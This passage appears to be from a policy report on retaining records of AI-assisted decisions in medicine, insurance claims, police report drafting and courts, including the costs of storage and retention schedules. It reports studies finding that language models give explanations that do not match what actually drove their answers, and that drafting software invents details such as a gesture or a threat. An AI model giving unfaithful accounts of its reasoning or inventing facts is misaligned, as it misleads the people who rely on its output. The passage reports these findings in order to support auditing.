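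In another test, Afolabi and colleagues had the models quote the part of the question behind each reasoning step. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again, and only about 10% of removals changed the answer. They conclude that the removals helped more often than they harmed, which suggests rationalisation. The evidence for this is weak, because accuracy fell by one to five percentage points after the removals. Their measure compares two averages, and for ChatGPT the average for "helped" comes from the eight questions it had first got wrong. An answer can also stay the same after one removal if another clue supports it, as with the repeated lending limit.

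Patients may struggle to judge such explanations. Afolabi and colleagues showed five doctors and ten laypeople three models' answers to 30 real patient questions. The doctors rated some models clearly above others, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well.

In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton and colleagues changed facts about the patient instead of planting hints. They measured how much each fact affected a model's answers to medical licensing questions, and how often the model's explanations implied that the fact mattered. A score of 1 would mean that the two matched closely. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 (interval 0.18 to 0.77), and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. All three models are now old. Clinical test results tended to have a relatively large effect on the answers, but explanations cited some of them often and others rarely. In the scan case, then, an explanation that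 didn't mention the new kidney result would be weak evidence that the model never received it.

### Patient details that change the advice

Some details should rarely affect medical advice. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient's background. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs.

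According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, all nine models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. They also recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for patients labelled as high-income than for those labelled as low- or middle-income. Neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines justified these differences.

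The result for imaging suggests that if the prompt described the patient as unemployed, that word might have contributed to the advice against the scan, even though the kidney result is a sufficient medical reason. Replaying one patient's prompt may not reveal this effect, so the hospital needs paired tests on many cases, like those for loan applications.

Medical biases also differ between models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compared three Chinese models and found that one of them, Qwen, suggested transferring uninsured patients more often and gave lower estimates of women's need for pain medication.

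### Notes drafted from a recorded visit

Some doctors record the conversation with the patient and let software draft the note. This can produce four records: the audio, a transcript, the model's first draft and the note the doctor signs. The signed note goes into the chart. The vendor, the settings and the hospital's contract determine what happens to the other three. Some organisations delete the audio soon after the doctor signs, and others keep it for a while to check quality.

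Suppose the patient says, "I stopped the blood thinner in March", and the signed note reads "takes a blood thinner". If the hospital has kept only the signed note, it can't tell whether the mistake came from the doctor or the software. The software's first draft would show whether the doctor introduced the error or failed to correct it. The transcript would show whether the software transcribed the patient's words incorrectly or made the mistake when drafting the note from a correct transcript. If the transcript is wrong too, only the audio can prove what the patient said.

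There are also reasonable arguments for deleting the recording. It captures things that no medical note needs, such as an argument with a relative, and every copy is another risk to patient confidentiality. Some patients may say less if they know the hospital will keep the recording. The doctor also takes responsibility for the note by signing it, whoever wrote the first draft. Hospitals may have a less admirable reason too, to prevent a patient's lawyer from searching old recordings for anything the doctor missed.

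Linzmayer and Elhadad cite research on diagnostic errors that staff copied from one note to the next until the errors read like confirmed history. A model that later reads the chart can't check where such a statement came from.

A small change of wording could matter. In their experiment, a wrong assertion raised the chance that GPT-5.4 would give the wrong answer by 4 percentage points when they attributed it to the patient, 53 with no attribution and 71 when they attributed it to an authority. If drafting software turns "the patient thinks she may be allergic to contrast dye" into "allergic to contrast dye", a later model might give the statement far more weight. The figures come from multiple-choice questions and may not hold for real charts, but they are a good reason to keep the first draft and the transcript, where a reviewer could find the missing words.

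A sensible compromise is to store the first draft and the doctor's edits with the signed note, and to keep the transcript for as long as the patient is likely to dispute the note. The hospital could delete the audio once the patient has had a fair chance to read the note and ask for corrections. It should stop deleting as soon as someone complains, and log what it deleted and when, so that nobody mistakes a routine deletion for a cover-up.

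Some drafting tools also add suggestions, such as "repeat the kidney test in three months". If nobody said this during the visit, the tool is advising the doctor as well as writing down the conversation. The hospital also needs to keep the prompt and any retrieved context in that case, because the transcript won't show where the suggestion came from.

### Records in a lawsuit over denied coverage

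When an insurer refuses to pay for care, the patient may need to know whether a person or a program made the decision. This question is central to a proposed class action in Minnesota, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program called nH Predict to deny care after hospital stays. UnitedHealth had promised in its coverage documents that clinical staff and physicians would make such decisions. It disputes that the program makes coverage decisions.

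The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) requires the company to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgement. The company must also produce records of how its internal AI review board oversaw the program, and of how the company evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations about care. The evaluation and pay records could show, for example, whether managers penalised employees who departed from the program's output.

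The judge also required UnitedHealth to produce policies and training material going back to January 2017, although the company says it began using the program in July 2019. This lets the plaintiffs compare the company's practices before and after. An insurer that introduces an AI tool should therefore record how its staff made decisions beforehand, including how often they denied claims, because it can't reconstruct this later.

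But the judge refused to make the insurer produce the program's data, rules and source code, or the medical guidelines behind it, because she wasn't persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, likewise link the scope of the order to the claim that the insurer broke its own promises about who would decide. A patient who claimed instead that a tool had applied an outdated guideline would have a much stronger argument for seeing that guideline. The insurer can't know in advance which claim a patient will bring, so it should keep records both of who decided and of the tool and guidelines used.

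In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave UnitedHealth more time to produce the documents. The March order left open whether the program made the coverage decisions. Like the bank with its loan officer, an insurer in that position would need to record, for each claim, what the tool predicted, which medical files the physician opened and what the physician decided. It would also need to count how often its physicians departed from the tool's output.

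## Explaining AI use in policing and the courts

A court can keep someone in jail based on a police report before a lawyer has read it. In November 2026, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, had to decide whether there was enough evidence to hold a suspected drunk driver. The trooper's statement ended with a notice that an AI tool called Truleo had helped generate it from the officer's own account, but that account wasn't in the file. According to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, the commissioner released the suspect, writing that he could not weigh the allegations without knowing how much the AI had written.

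A bank can reverse a mistaken denial, but in a criminal case someone may already have lost their liberty. The defence also has a right to challenge the evidence, usually by questioning the officer who signed the report. A lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs told a conference in 2026, "The software does not testify" (Police1, *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*). The officer may testify a year later, after rereading the report to refresh their memory. If the software added a detail, the officer may sincerely remember seeing it. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that misleading information received after an event can change what a witness remembers.

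### From body-camera audio to a signed report

The best-documented tool is Draft One, which the body-camera company Axon released in April 2024. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the camera's audio uploads automatically when an officer stops recording, and software transcribes it. About five minutes later, the officer can request a draft by selecting the recordings and entering the incident type, the charge level and whether there was an arrest. The officer can also type or dictate extra notes. The model then generates a narrative of up to about 800 words, with marked gaps where the audio lacked information. The officer edits it and signs a statement that it matches their recollection.

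The software doesn't process the video, so a sentence about a gesture must come from something a person said, the officer's notes, or another part of the report form, or else the model made it up.

Axon offers optional safeguards against officers signing reports they haven't checked. One inserts absurd errors that the officer must delete, such as a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", but the officer can delete them without checking anything else. Phoenix police are using such errors in a trial that runs until the end of December, according to ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026). Another setting requires the officer to change between 10 and 40% of the words, and moving words around counts as a change. Mother Jones' *Government documents show police disabling AI oversight tools* (2025) found from public records that departments had almost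 uniformly turned such features off.

Plausible errors are harder to catch. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time*, describe a test of Draft One reported by Australia's ABC News. According to the draft, a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the recording she said there were no threats.

### Why Axon did not keep the drafts

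The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported in July 2025 that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version. Officers who used another company's records system copied the text into it, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. If the signed report contained a false statement, nobody could tell from the records whether the officer or the software had written it.

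Axon had chosen this design. One of its product managers told a police audience that the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers", and that customers wouldn't have to worry about extra copies. Another Axon employee compared the tool to a word processor, since police don't have to save every draft an officer types. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a typed draft, has two authors. EFF's argument is better because a lawyer can ask an officer why they rewrote their own sentence, but a language model asked about its sentence can only generate an explanation afterwards, which may be unfaithful.

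Comparing the generated draft with the submitted report was technically possible. An Axon document (2025) on analysing officers' edits describes doing this automatically and storing the resulting assessments.

Some police forces couldn't list the reports that involved AI. Palm Beach County's sheriff required a disclosure in each report written with Axon's Draft One software, so staff searched for "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't search for theirs. Mother Jones found that Lafayette had switched off the notice that the software added by default. A Lafayette captain wrote in 2024 that he knew of no AI-assisted report reaching a live court hearing but could "almost guarantee" that some had been used in plea deals.

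### California's SB 524

California's legislature responded with SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 524* (2025), police agencies must have a policy requiring any official report written fully or partly by AI to disclose that fact and carry the officer's signature. The disclosure must appear on every page, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and the recordings the AI drew on.

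California's *Penal Code section 13663* defines a first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". The draft does not count as the officer's statement. The state Assembly added that provision in amendments that also narrowed the audit trail, according to a floor analysis by the California Legislature.

The clearest effect so far is a change to Axon's product. The company announced a setting, due in December 2025, that lets American police agencies keep the original draft. It is off by default, so agencies in California have to turn it on. A separate setting deletes each draft when the agency deletes the recordings it was based on. Using that setting would break the law if the agency keeps reports longer than recordings, and Axon warns against this in its guide.

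Axon also now offers a department-wide report on Draft One use, which EFF had found missing. By default, the software does not draft reports on felonies or arrests, but agencies can allow both. Another log shows whether an officer was blocked from getting a draft because of the incident type and then changed the type to get one.

SB 524 still leaves out part of what the model received. Axon doesn't store the notes that officers type or dictate before the draft, and its log shows only whether they supplied any. The guide also doesn't make clear which version Axon keeps if an officer asks for a longer draft before inserting the text into the report.

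In July 2026, The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reported that at least two states, California and Utah, had laws requiring disclosure when police reports are written with AI. A defence lawyer who sees the disclosure can ask for the AI's draft, but this helps only if the draft still exists.

Elsewhere, prosecutors have made their own rules. The office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses police narratives written with AI. Prosecutors in Maricopa County instead circulated a sample disclosure in November, in which the officer declares that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" and that the officer provided all the facts. That might be true of a tool that corrects grammar, but it would often be false for Draft One, which takes most of its facts from a transcript. The disclosure could therefore damage the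 officer's credibility.

The same commissioner later considered a Draft One report from police in Gilbert, Arizona. He found probable cause for two misdemeanours but gave the evidence limited weight because he knew little about the AI's contribution. He rejected a felony assault charge for a different reason: the narrative didn't show that the alleged victim feared imminent injury. Gilbert police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county raising such concerns. More careful disclaimers may not satisfy him, but the first draft would show him what the AI had written.

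### One sentence in three versions

Suppose an officer stops a man outside a shop after a report of theft and uses force while arresting him. The defence lawyer obtains the recording, the first draft and the signed report, and compares them.

| Statement | Audio | First draft | Signed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer told the man to keep his hands visible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The man said he was getting his phone | Yes | Yes | No |
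| The man reached towards his waistband | No | Yes | Yes |

The sentence about the waistband matters most, because it could justify the force. With only the audio and the report, the lawyer can show that nobody mentioned a waistband during the stop, but the officer can reply, "I saw him do it and wrote it down afterwards."

The first draft shows that the sentence was there before the officer started editing. But it doesn't prove that the model invented it, because the officer may have typed "reached for waistband" into the notes. We can rule that out if the audit trail shows that the officer supplied no notes and the rest of the report form contains nothing similar. The model may then have invented the gesture, or the man may have said that he had dropped a receipt in the "waste bin", which the software transcribed as "waistband".

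The draft also shows that the officer had the remark about the phone on screen and removed it. The officer may have had an innocent reason, such as shortening the report, but the lawyer can now ask why.

| Retained item | What the defence lawyer can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and video | What people said, and perhaps where the man's hands were | Who wrote the sentence |
| Transcript | Whether the software misheard a word | What the model did with the transcript |
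| First draft | The sentence preceded the officer's edits | Whether it came from the notes or the model |
| Officer's notes | Whether the officer supplied the detail | Whether the detail was true |
| Audit trail | Who requested the draft, from which recordings, and when they signed | How carefully they read it |
| Signed report | What the officer vouched for | How each sentence got there |

An expert with the transcript, the full prompt and the same version of the model could also rerun the drafting step. If the waistband appeared in 30 of 100 drafts made without notes, that would show the tool could invent it, and the officer's account would need other evidence to support it. SB 524 doesn't require agencies to keep the full prompt or the model version, so this test might depend on Axon's cooperation or a court order.

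If the video clearly shows the man's hands at his sides, the sentence is false, whoever wrote it. The other records then help show whether the officer made it up or signed it without checking.

### The objections to keeping drafts

Police fairly object that a draft is unfinished work. An officer who carefully corrects an AI draft will leave many differences between it and the signed report, and a lawyer could present each one as a change of story, while an officer who signs without reading will leave no differences to question. California's rule that the draft isn't the officer's statement reduces this unfairness, because the lawyer can't treat the software's words as the officer's earlier account. Keeping the draft can also protect an honest officer, who could otherwise be accused of inventing a sentence that the software wrote.

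Storing the drafts costs very little. An 800-word draft takes up about five kilobytes, far less than a second of video. The main expense is the staff time needed to find the drafts, read them and remove protected information before disclosure. Under SB 524, the state reimburses local agencies if a state commission finds that the law imposes costs on them.

A stronger objection to keeping the first draft is that it may compromise witnesses' privacy. A microphone may pick up a neighbour's address or a remark about someone's medication, and the draft may include it even if the officer later removes it from the report. That is a reason to limit who can open the draft and to redact copies, but deleting the draft can harm someone else. Axon's records system deletes the whole original draft when staff redact part of a narrative to seal it. If the report concerned two defendants, a redaction made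 to protect one could destroy evidence that the other needs. Axon advises agencies that want to keep the draft to download it before redacting.

### What prosecutors must hand over

In the United States, *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the defendant and could affect the result. Later cases extended this to evidence about a witness's credibility, and to favourable evidence held by the police even if the prosecutor has never seen it. In the hypothetical case, prosecutors would probably have to disclose a draft that helps to show the software made up the waistband sentence.

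The duty doesn't help the defence if the draft no longer exists. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), losing evidence that might have helped the defence violates the federal Constitution only if the police acted in bad faith. An officer who closed a browser window, as the software was designed to allow, probably did not act in bad faith. A statute like SB 524 therefore gives the defence protection that the constitutional rule does not. State courts may also apply stricter rules.

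Plea deals weaken the protection further. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) that the Constitution doesn't require prosecutors to disclose evidence before a guilty plea if it only undermines a witness. A man who pleaded guilty because of the waistband sentence might never learn that the audio didn't contain it. His lawyer can best protect him by asking for the recording and the draft before advising him to plead guilty.

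### *State v. Loomis* and the secret risk score

Before language models, courts faced a different problem in explaining risk scores. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The scores were high, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing Loomis to prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company behind COMPAS kept its formula secret.

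The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records used to calculate his scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. Loomis could therefore correct a wrong answer, but he still couldn't find out how much any answer had counted. The court also held that a score must not decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required future reports to warn judges about the program's limits, including its secrecy.

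A court could have solved much of that problem by ordering the company to disclose its formula. An expert could then have entered Loomis's answers, changed one and measured the effect exactly. With a language model, the court can order the police or probation service to give the defendant the entire prompt. But even if the provider handed over the billions of numbers that make up the model, nobody could read the reasons for a particular answer from them. The defence would have to replay the decision, which would give only probabilities.

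A judge reading an AI-written summary of someone's criminal history needs to know whether the model left out an acquittal that was in the records it was given. A warning like the one in *Loomis* would therefore be of little use if it stated only that AI had been involved.

Public examples of language models in probation and sentencing are more modest than automated risk scores. The UK Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan for Justice* (2025) describes trials of software that transcribes and summarises probation officers' meetings. A summary could still lead to someone being sent back to prison if it turned "I missed the appointment because my bus was cancelled" into "admitted missing the appointment" and a later officer relied on it. The probation service would need the same records as a hospital that uses a model to draft notes from recorded visits.

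For a separate opinion in *United States v. Deleon* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means, a phrase that affected the length of a robber's sentence. The wording of the answers varied, but he found their substance consistent. He proposed using models only to supplement dictionaries and other legal sources. These examples don't show how often courts or probation services use language models, and an unrecorded use would be hard to discover.

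### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

Rule 702 requires expert testimony in American federal courts to be reliable. A party might avoid that requirement by presenting an AI system's output without an expert, for example through a technician who ran a facial recognition program but doesn't know how it works. The judges and lawyers who draft the federal evidence rules proposed Rule 707 to prevent this.

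The proposal is not in force. The first version came out in August 2025, and many commenters thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee revised the text in May but took no further action on it. The committee planned to have specialists examine the draft at its autumn meeting, which LexVisio (2026) dates to 15 October. If the committee goes ahead with the revised version, it will have to publish that version for comment again.

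Under the revised draft, a party offering AI evidence would normally need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and would have to notify the other side. The accompanying note suggests that judges ask which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually find that the party hasn't shown it to be reliable. But an expert could overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and producing tests that show a low error rate, which is the realistic option for a language model.

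Rule 707 would probably do little about police reports. It covers output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, but an officer's account of an arrest is ordinary factual testimony. The federal rules of evidence also generally don't apply to bail, preliminary hearings, sentencing or decisions to revoke probation, so Rule 707 wouldn't help a defendant in Eric Loomis's position or someone held in jail because of an AI-written arrest narrative.

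### Police logs in the EU and the UK

Article 25 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680), a data protection law, requires automated police systems to log when someone collects, changes, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data. For consultation and disclosure, the log must be enough to establish the reason and time and, where possible, who was involved. Police can use these logs in criminal proceedings and to check that their own staff acted lawfully. These duties already apply, unlike the EU AI Act's logging rules.

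The UK has a similar duty in section 62 of the Data Protection Act 2018, although in 2025 Parliament removed the requirement to log a reason for consultation and disclosure. In the invented case, such a log could show that an officer changed the report at 6:40 pm and that someone erased a draft a minute later. It would not have to contain the text of either version, so the lawyer would know that a draft had existed but could not find the waistband sentence in it.

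In England and Wales, a rule written for paper files comes closer to what the defence needs. The code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 tells police to keep final witness statements and any drafts whose content differs from the final version. It also covers other material that may be relevant to the investigation. That would probably include a draft containing the man's remark about his phone, which the signed version omits, even if police argued that text generated by software isn't a draft of the officer's statement until the officer adopts it.

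## What the records cost and how long to keep them

Banks, hospitals and police forces can store the text of a decision very cheaply, even with the whole prompt included. In the loan case, the prompt, reasoning and answer come to 25,500 tokens. According to OpenAI, a token is roughly four characters of English. Each character of plain English takes one byte, so the record is about 102 kilobytes, and a million such records would take about 102 gigabytes before compression.

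Standard storage in a US region costs about $0.02 per gigabyte per month, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*. Google bills in gibibytes, which are 7% larger than gigabytes, so a million loan records cost about $1.90 a month to store. Writing them adds a one-time charge of $5.

### Recordings and internal activations

A model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates at each layer as it processes a token, take up far more space than text. Take a model with 80 layers that produces 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, and stores each number in two bytes:

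80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 megabytes per token

25,500 tokens × 1.3 megabytes ≈ 33 gigabytes per decision

The table compares this with other material an organisation might keep. The sizes of the scans and recordings are assumptions, and real sizes vary with quality.

| Material | Assumption | Size of one | Monthly storage for a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the loan decision | 4 bytes a token | 102 KB | $1.90 |
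| Scanned documents | 10 pages of 500 KB | 5 MB | $93 |
| Audio of a medical visit | 20 minutes at 64 kilobits a second | 9.6 MB | $180 |
| CT scan | 500 images of 512 × 512 pixels, 2 bytes a pixel | 262 MB | $4,900 |
| Body-camera video | 30 minutes at 5 megabits a second | 1.1 GB | $21,000 |
| Internal activations | As calculated above | 33 GB | $620,000 |

Almost nobody keeps activations, and even researchers who study them often don't. *Llama Scope* (2024), a project to interpret a much smaller model, reports that the activations it used took up 4,096 times as much space per token as the text. The project regenerated them when needed instead of saving them. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes the same approach, which saves storage but repeats the computation. A large laboratory can afford to store far more. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data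 for *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of tools for interpreting its Gemma 3 models. A bank that kept its activations would reach that amount after about 3.3 million loan decisions.

A bank that runs an open-weight model can keep the weights instead and regenerate the activations for any disputed decision. A model the size of the one in the example has roughly 70 billion parameters and takes up about 140 gigabytes, as much as the activations from four decisions.

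Cheaper storage classes save a lot on video but little on text. Google's archive class would cut the monthly bill for the million videos from $21,000 to about $1,300, plus a fee for reading them. But writing a file to the archive costs ten times as much as writing one to standard storage, so keeping a million loan records for 25 months costs about $53 in either class. AWS's *Amazon S3* lists a minimum billed size of 128 kilobytes per file in its infrequent-access classes, over a quarter more than the loan record takes up. The bank could avoid these charges by bundling a thousand records into one file, but it would then have to rewrite the whole bundle to delete one applicant's record.

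Storage prices may also rise. *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* (Kovar, 2026) reports that NetApp, a storage company, raised prices for its hard-drive products by up to 40%. The head of OVHcloud, a French cloud company, expects memory and storage costs to keep pushing up cloud prices in 2027 and 2028, according to ITPro's *OVHcloud chief issues customer price warning amid surging hardware costs*. A 40% rise would increase the monthly bill by less than a dollar for a million loan texts, but by more than $8,000 for a million videos.

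### Storing repeated text once

Much of each prompt is the same for every applicant. Suppose 12,000 of the 20,000 prompt tokens are standing instructions and policy passages, in 24 pieces of 500 tokens each. If the bank stores each distinct piece once, each applicant's record can hold 24 hashes in place of the text. At 64 characters each, the hashes take up about 1.5 kilobytes instead of 48, so the record shrinks from 102 kilobytes to about 56. Storing 5,000 distinct pieces would add only about 10 megabytes to the whole collection.

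This saves less than a dollar a month on a million decisions. The saving is proportionally larger when the software calls the model several times and resends the earlier text each time. Ten calls that each contain the same 20,000 tokens take up 800 kilobytes if the bank stores every prompt in full, and 80 kilobytes if it stores the shared text once.

A better reason to store passages this way is that it makes affected applicants easier to find. A reviewer who discovers the 43% limit can search for the passage's hash and list every applicant whose prompt contained that passage. The bank can also keep its policy text, which contains no personal data, after deleting the applicants' records.

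The software has to divide the text at the same points each time. If it inserts an applicant's name into the middle of a policy passage, the hash changes and the bank stores another copy, which contains personal data. Deleting a shared passage damages every record that refers to it, so the bank must keep each passage until the last of those records expires, and it needs a backup in case one is deleted by mistake.

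### Costs beyond storage

Companies that sell monitoring software often charge for each gigabyte a customer sends them. At an assumed fee of $0.50 per gigabyte, sending the text of a million loan decisions would cost $51, more than storing it for two years. The bank can avoid most of this cost by keeping the text outside the monitoring system.

Each backup adds storage charges, and a copy in a second region adds transfer fees. Google Cloud charges the same rate for old versions of files, and for deleted files that can still be recovered, as for live ones. So if a bank deletes records and its bill doesn't change, it may still have them.

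Staff time costs much more than any of these. Someone has to decide who may open the records and check who did. When an applicant asks for an explanation, someone has to find the record, remove other people's information and have a lawyer read the reply. If this takes two hours at an assumed $100 an hour, each request costs $200, as much as storing the text of a million decisions for almost nine years. If one applicant in a thousand asks, a million decisions lead to 1,000 requests and $200,000 of work. A complete record may reduce that cost, because staff don't have to search for missing pieces.

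Replays are affordable while the provider still offers the model. The 400 runs in the loan case use 8 million input tokens and 2.2 million output tokens, which cost $95 in total at assumed prices of $5 and $25 per million.

Running an old model yourself costs more. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports that in January 2026 one type of large AI server cost $39.80 an hour to reserve in most regions, with a minimum of one day. A day would cost about $955 and a year about $350,000, so the bank should rent a server only when it has disputes to test. A smaller server might be enough for one applicant. *Amazon-Aktie*, an article on the German site finanzen.net, describes a later price increase of about 15% that included servers with the older A100 chip.

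The bank should also check that it can still rent suitable hardware. AWS's chief executive said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server, according to TechTarget's *Cloud infrastructure suffers AI growing pains*, so older chips may remain available for years. He also said that newer chips get much of their efficiency from less precise arithmetic. An archived model may give slightly different results on newer chips, so the bank should test it on them while the old ones are still available.

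### A retention schedule

The table lists the minimum periods that apply in credit, medicine and policing.

| Rule | Records covered | Minimum period | Effect on the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | Six months, once the duties apply | Too short for late requests under Article 86, which sets no deadline |
| Regulation B | The application and information used to evaluate it | 25 months after notice of the decision | Safest to apply to the whole decision record |
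| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Records needed to demonstrate compliance | Three years after the decision, from 1 January 2027 | Usually the longest period for a Colorado lender |
| HIPAA documentation rule | Security policies and other required documents | Six years after creation or the last day in effect, whichever is later | Sets no period for prompts or patient charts |
| California SB 524 | First AI draft of a police report | As long as the agency keeps the official report | The agency must not delete drafts on the schedule for recordings |

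When several rules cover the same record, a bank should keep it until the last retention period ends. Suppose a Colorado bank denies a loan on 1 March 2027 and sends the notice on 20 March. The Regulation B retention period ends on 20 April 2029 and the Colorado period on 1 March 2030, so the bank should keep the record until at least 1 March 2030. If it reconsiders the application and decides again in December 2027, a new period starts for the second decision. The bank should keep the first record for as long as the second, because a reviewer can't explain the new decision without it.

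The schedule also needs a maximum retention period. Under the GDPR, an organisation may keep personal data only for as long as its purpose for holding the data requires. Defending against lawsuits might be such a purpose. If applicants had five years to sue, the bank could justify keeping the prompt, the output and the record of the officer's actions until March 2032. It should write down this reason and name someone to review it. Low storage costs don't justify keeping records, and neither should the chance that they might be needed someday, since that would justify keeping everything forever.

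A dispute suspends the deletion schedule. Suppose the applicant complains on 10 February 2030, less than three weeks before the bank would have deleted the record. The bank places a hold on the record, and its deletion software has to check for holds before removing anything. The hold must also cover whatever the record refers to, such as the shared passages, the history of lending policies and any stored model weights. If the provider keeps relevant logs, the bank should ask the provider in writing to preserve them.

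In the loan case, the bank should extend the hold to every decision made with the same outdated passage, because those applicants may have the same complaint. It should also give each hold an owner and a review date, because a forgotten hold would keep the data indefinitely. When the dispute ends, the ordinary schedule applies again, and the bank deletes any record already past its maximum period.

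### Keeping every decision, only denials or a sample

A bank could store less by keeping full records of only some decisions. The table assumes a million decisions, 30% of them denials.

| Full records kept | Monthly storage | What the bank can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | $1.90 | Explain any decision and compare similar applicants | Nothing that the other choices allow |
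| Denials only | $0.57 | Explain each denial | Compare denied applicants with approved ones |
| Random 5% | $0.10 | Estimate how common an error is | Explain most individual decisions |

A bank needs to keep records of approvals as well as denials, even though people rarely ask why they got a loan. An applicant may ask why the bank approved someone else with the same debts and overdrafts, and the bank can't answer without that person's record. It also needs the approvals to detect unequal treatment, because it can't calculate denial rates from denials alone. Suppose it denied 60 applicants with three overdrafts from the north of a city and 60 from the south. If it approved another 40 such applicants from the north and 240 from the south, the denial rate was 60% in the north and 20% in the south.

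Keeping records only of denials also misses mistaken approvals. The old manual in the loan case was too strict, so every applicant it harmed was denied. If the old limit had been 48% instead of 43%, the bank would have approved people who didn't meet its current policy, and it would have no record of how that happened. US lenders also have a legal reason to keep records of approvals, since the 25-month rule in Regulation B isn't limited to denials.

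A random sample helps find common faults. If the old manual affected 2,000 of the million decisions, a 5% sample would contain about 100 of them, enough to alert the bank. It would not help the other roughly 1,900 applicants, whose prompts would be gone. The bank must choose the sample at random, without looking at the outcome. If staff save whatever seems interesting, the bank can't use the sample to estimate how often an error occurs.

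In medicine and policing, staff often can't tell at the time which decisions will matter later. When the hospital's model advised against the CT scan, nothing seemed to have gone wrong, and the tumour was found two months later. A hospital that stored only the recommendations it knew were harmful would have had no reason to store that one. A police force can't know which sentence in a routine report a defence lawyer will dispute.

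Keeping only denials saves $1.33 a month, so storage cost is a poor reason to discard text. It is a better reason to keep less video, where the law allows. Privacy is a stronger reason to keep less text, because full records of every decision would include the finances of 700,000 approved applicants, most of whom will never complain. Once the minimum retention period for an approval has passed, the bank could replace the full record with a short one containing the main financial figures, the hashes of the policy passages and the outcome. The bank could still compare applicants on those figures, but it could no longer replay the approvals.

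## Protecting the people described in the records

A full decision record lets a bank explain a denial, but it also gives anyone who opens it a detailed picture of the applicant's life. The bank already had most of this information, but the prompt puts it all in one file. Before that, the application may have been in one system, the bank statement in another and notes of a phone call in a third, and few employees could open all three.

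### What the record adds to the bank's files

Suppose the bank statement shows monthly payments to a clinic and a pharmacy, and the application mentions shorter working hours. The reasoning trace might include the sentence "The applicant may have a chronic illness, which could reduce future income." The applicant never told the bank this, and it may be false. The sentence is still the applicant's personal data under the GDPR, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017) that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), the Court treated customers' orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. A sentence about a possible illness would probably get that protection too.

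*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested whether models combine fragments from several tools into a sensitive conclusion. Four models each ran 1,000 cases with reasoning on. The conclusion appeared in the trace in 3,295 of the 4,000 cases, and only in the trace in 440 (11% of all cases). The researchers built the cases to provoke such conclusions, so the rate for loan files could be much lower.

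The record also describes people other than the applicant. The applicant's bank statement may name a brother who lent them money or a former spouse who receives child support. If the search step looks through old case notes, it may add another customer's details to the prompt. These people don't know they are in the record, so they are unlikely to ask the bank to delete their details.

The easiest protection is to leave sensitive details out of the prompt. A lender may need the total of an applicant's monthly payments, but not the name of a clinic that receives one of them. If the model does receive the name, the lender has to keep it in the record, because even details that seem irrelevant, such as a sentence about religion, can affect a lending decision.

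### Private data in reasoning traces

Reasoning traces can contain private data even when the model has been told to leave it out, so storing them with ordinary technical logs is risky. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models invented profiles with 26 fields, such as age and health conditions, and asked whether to share one field for a task such as booking a restaurant. They told the models to use placeholders for private data in their reasoning, but seven of the eight reasoning models did so in about 1% of traces or fewer. Depending on the model, 19 to 78% of traces contained private data from the profile, usually the value the model was asked about.

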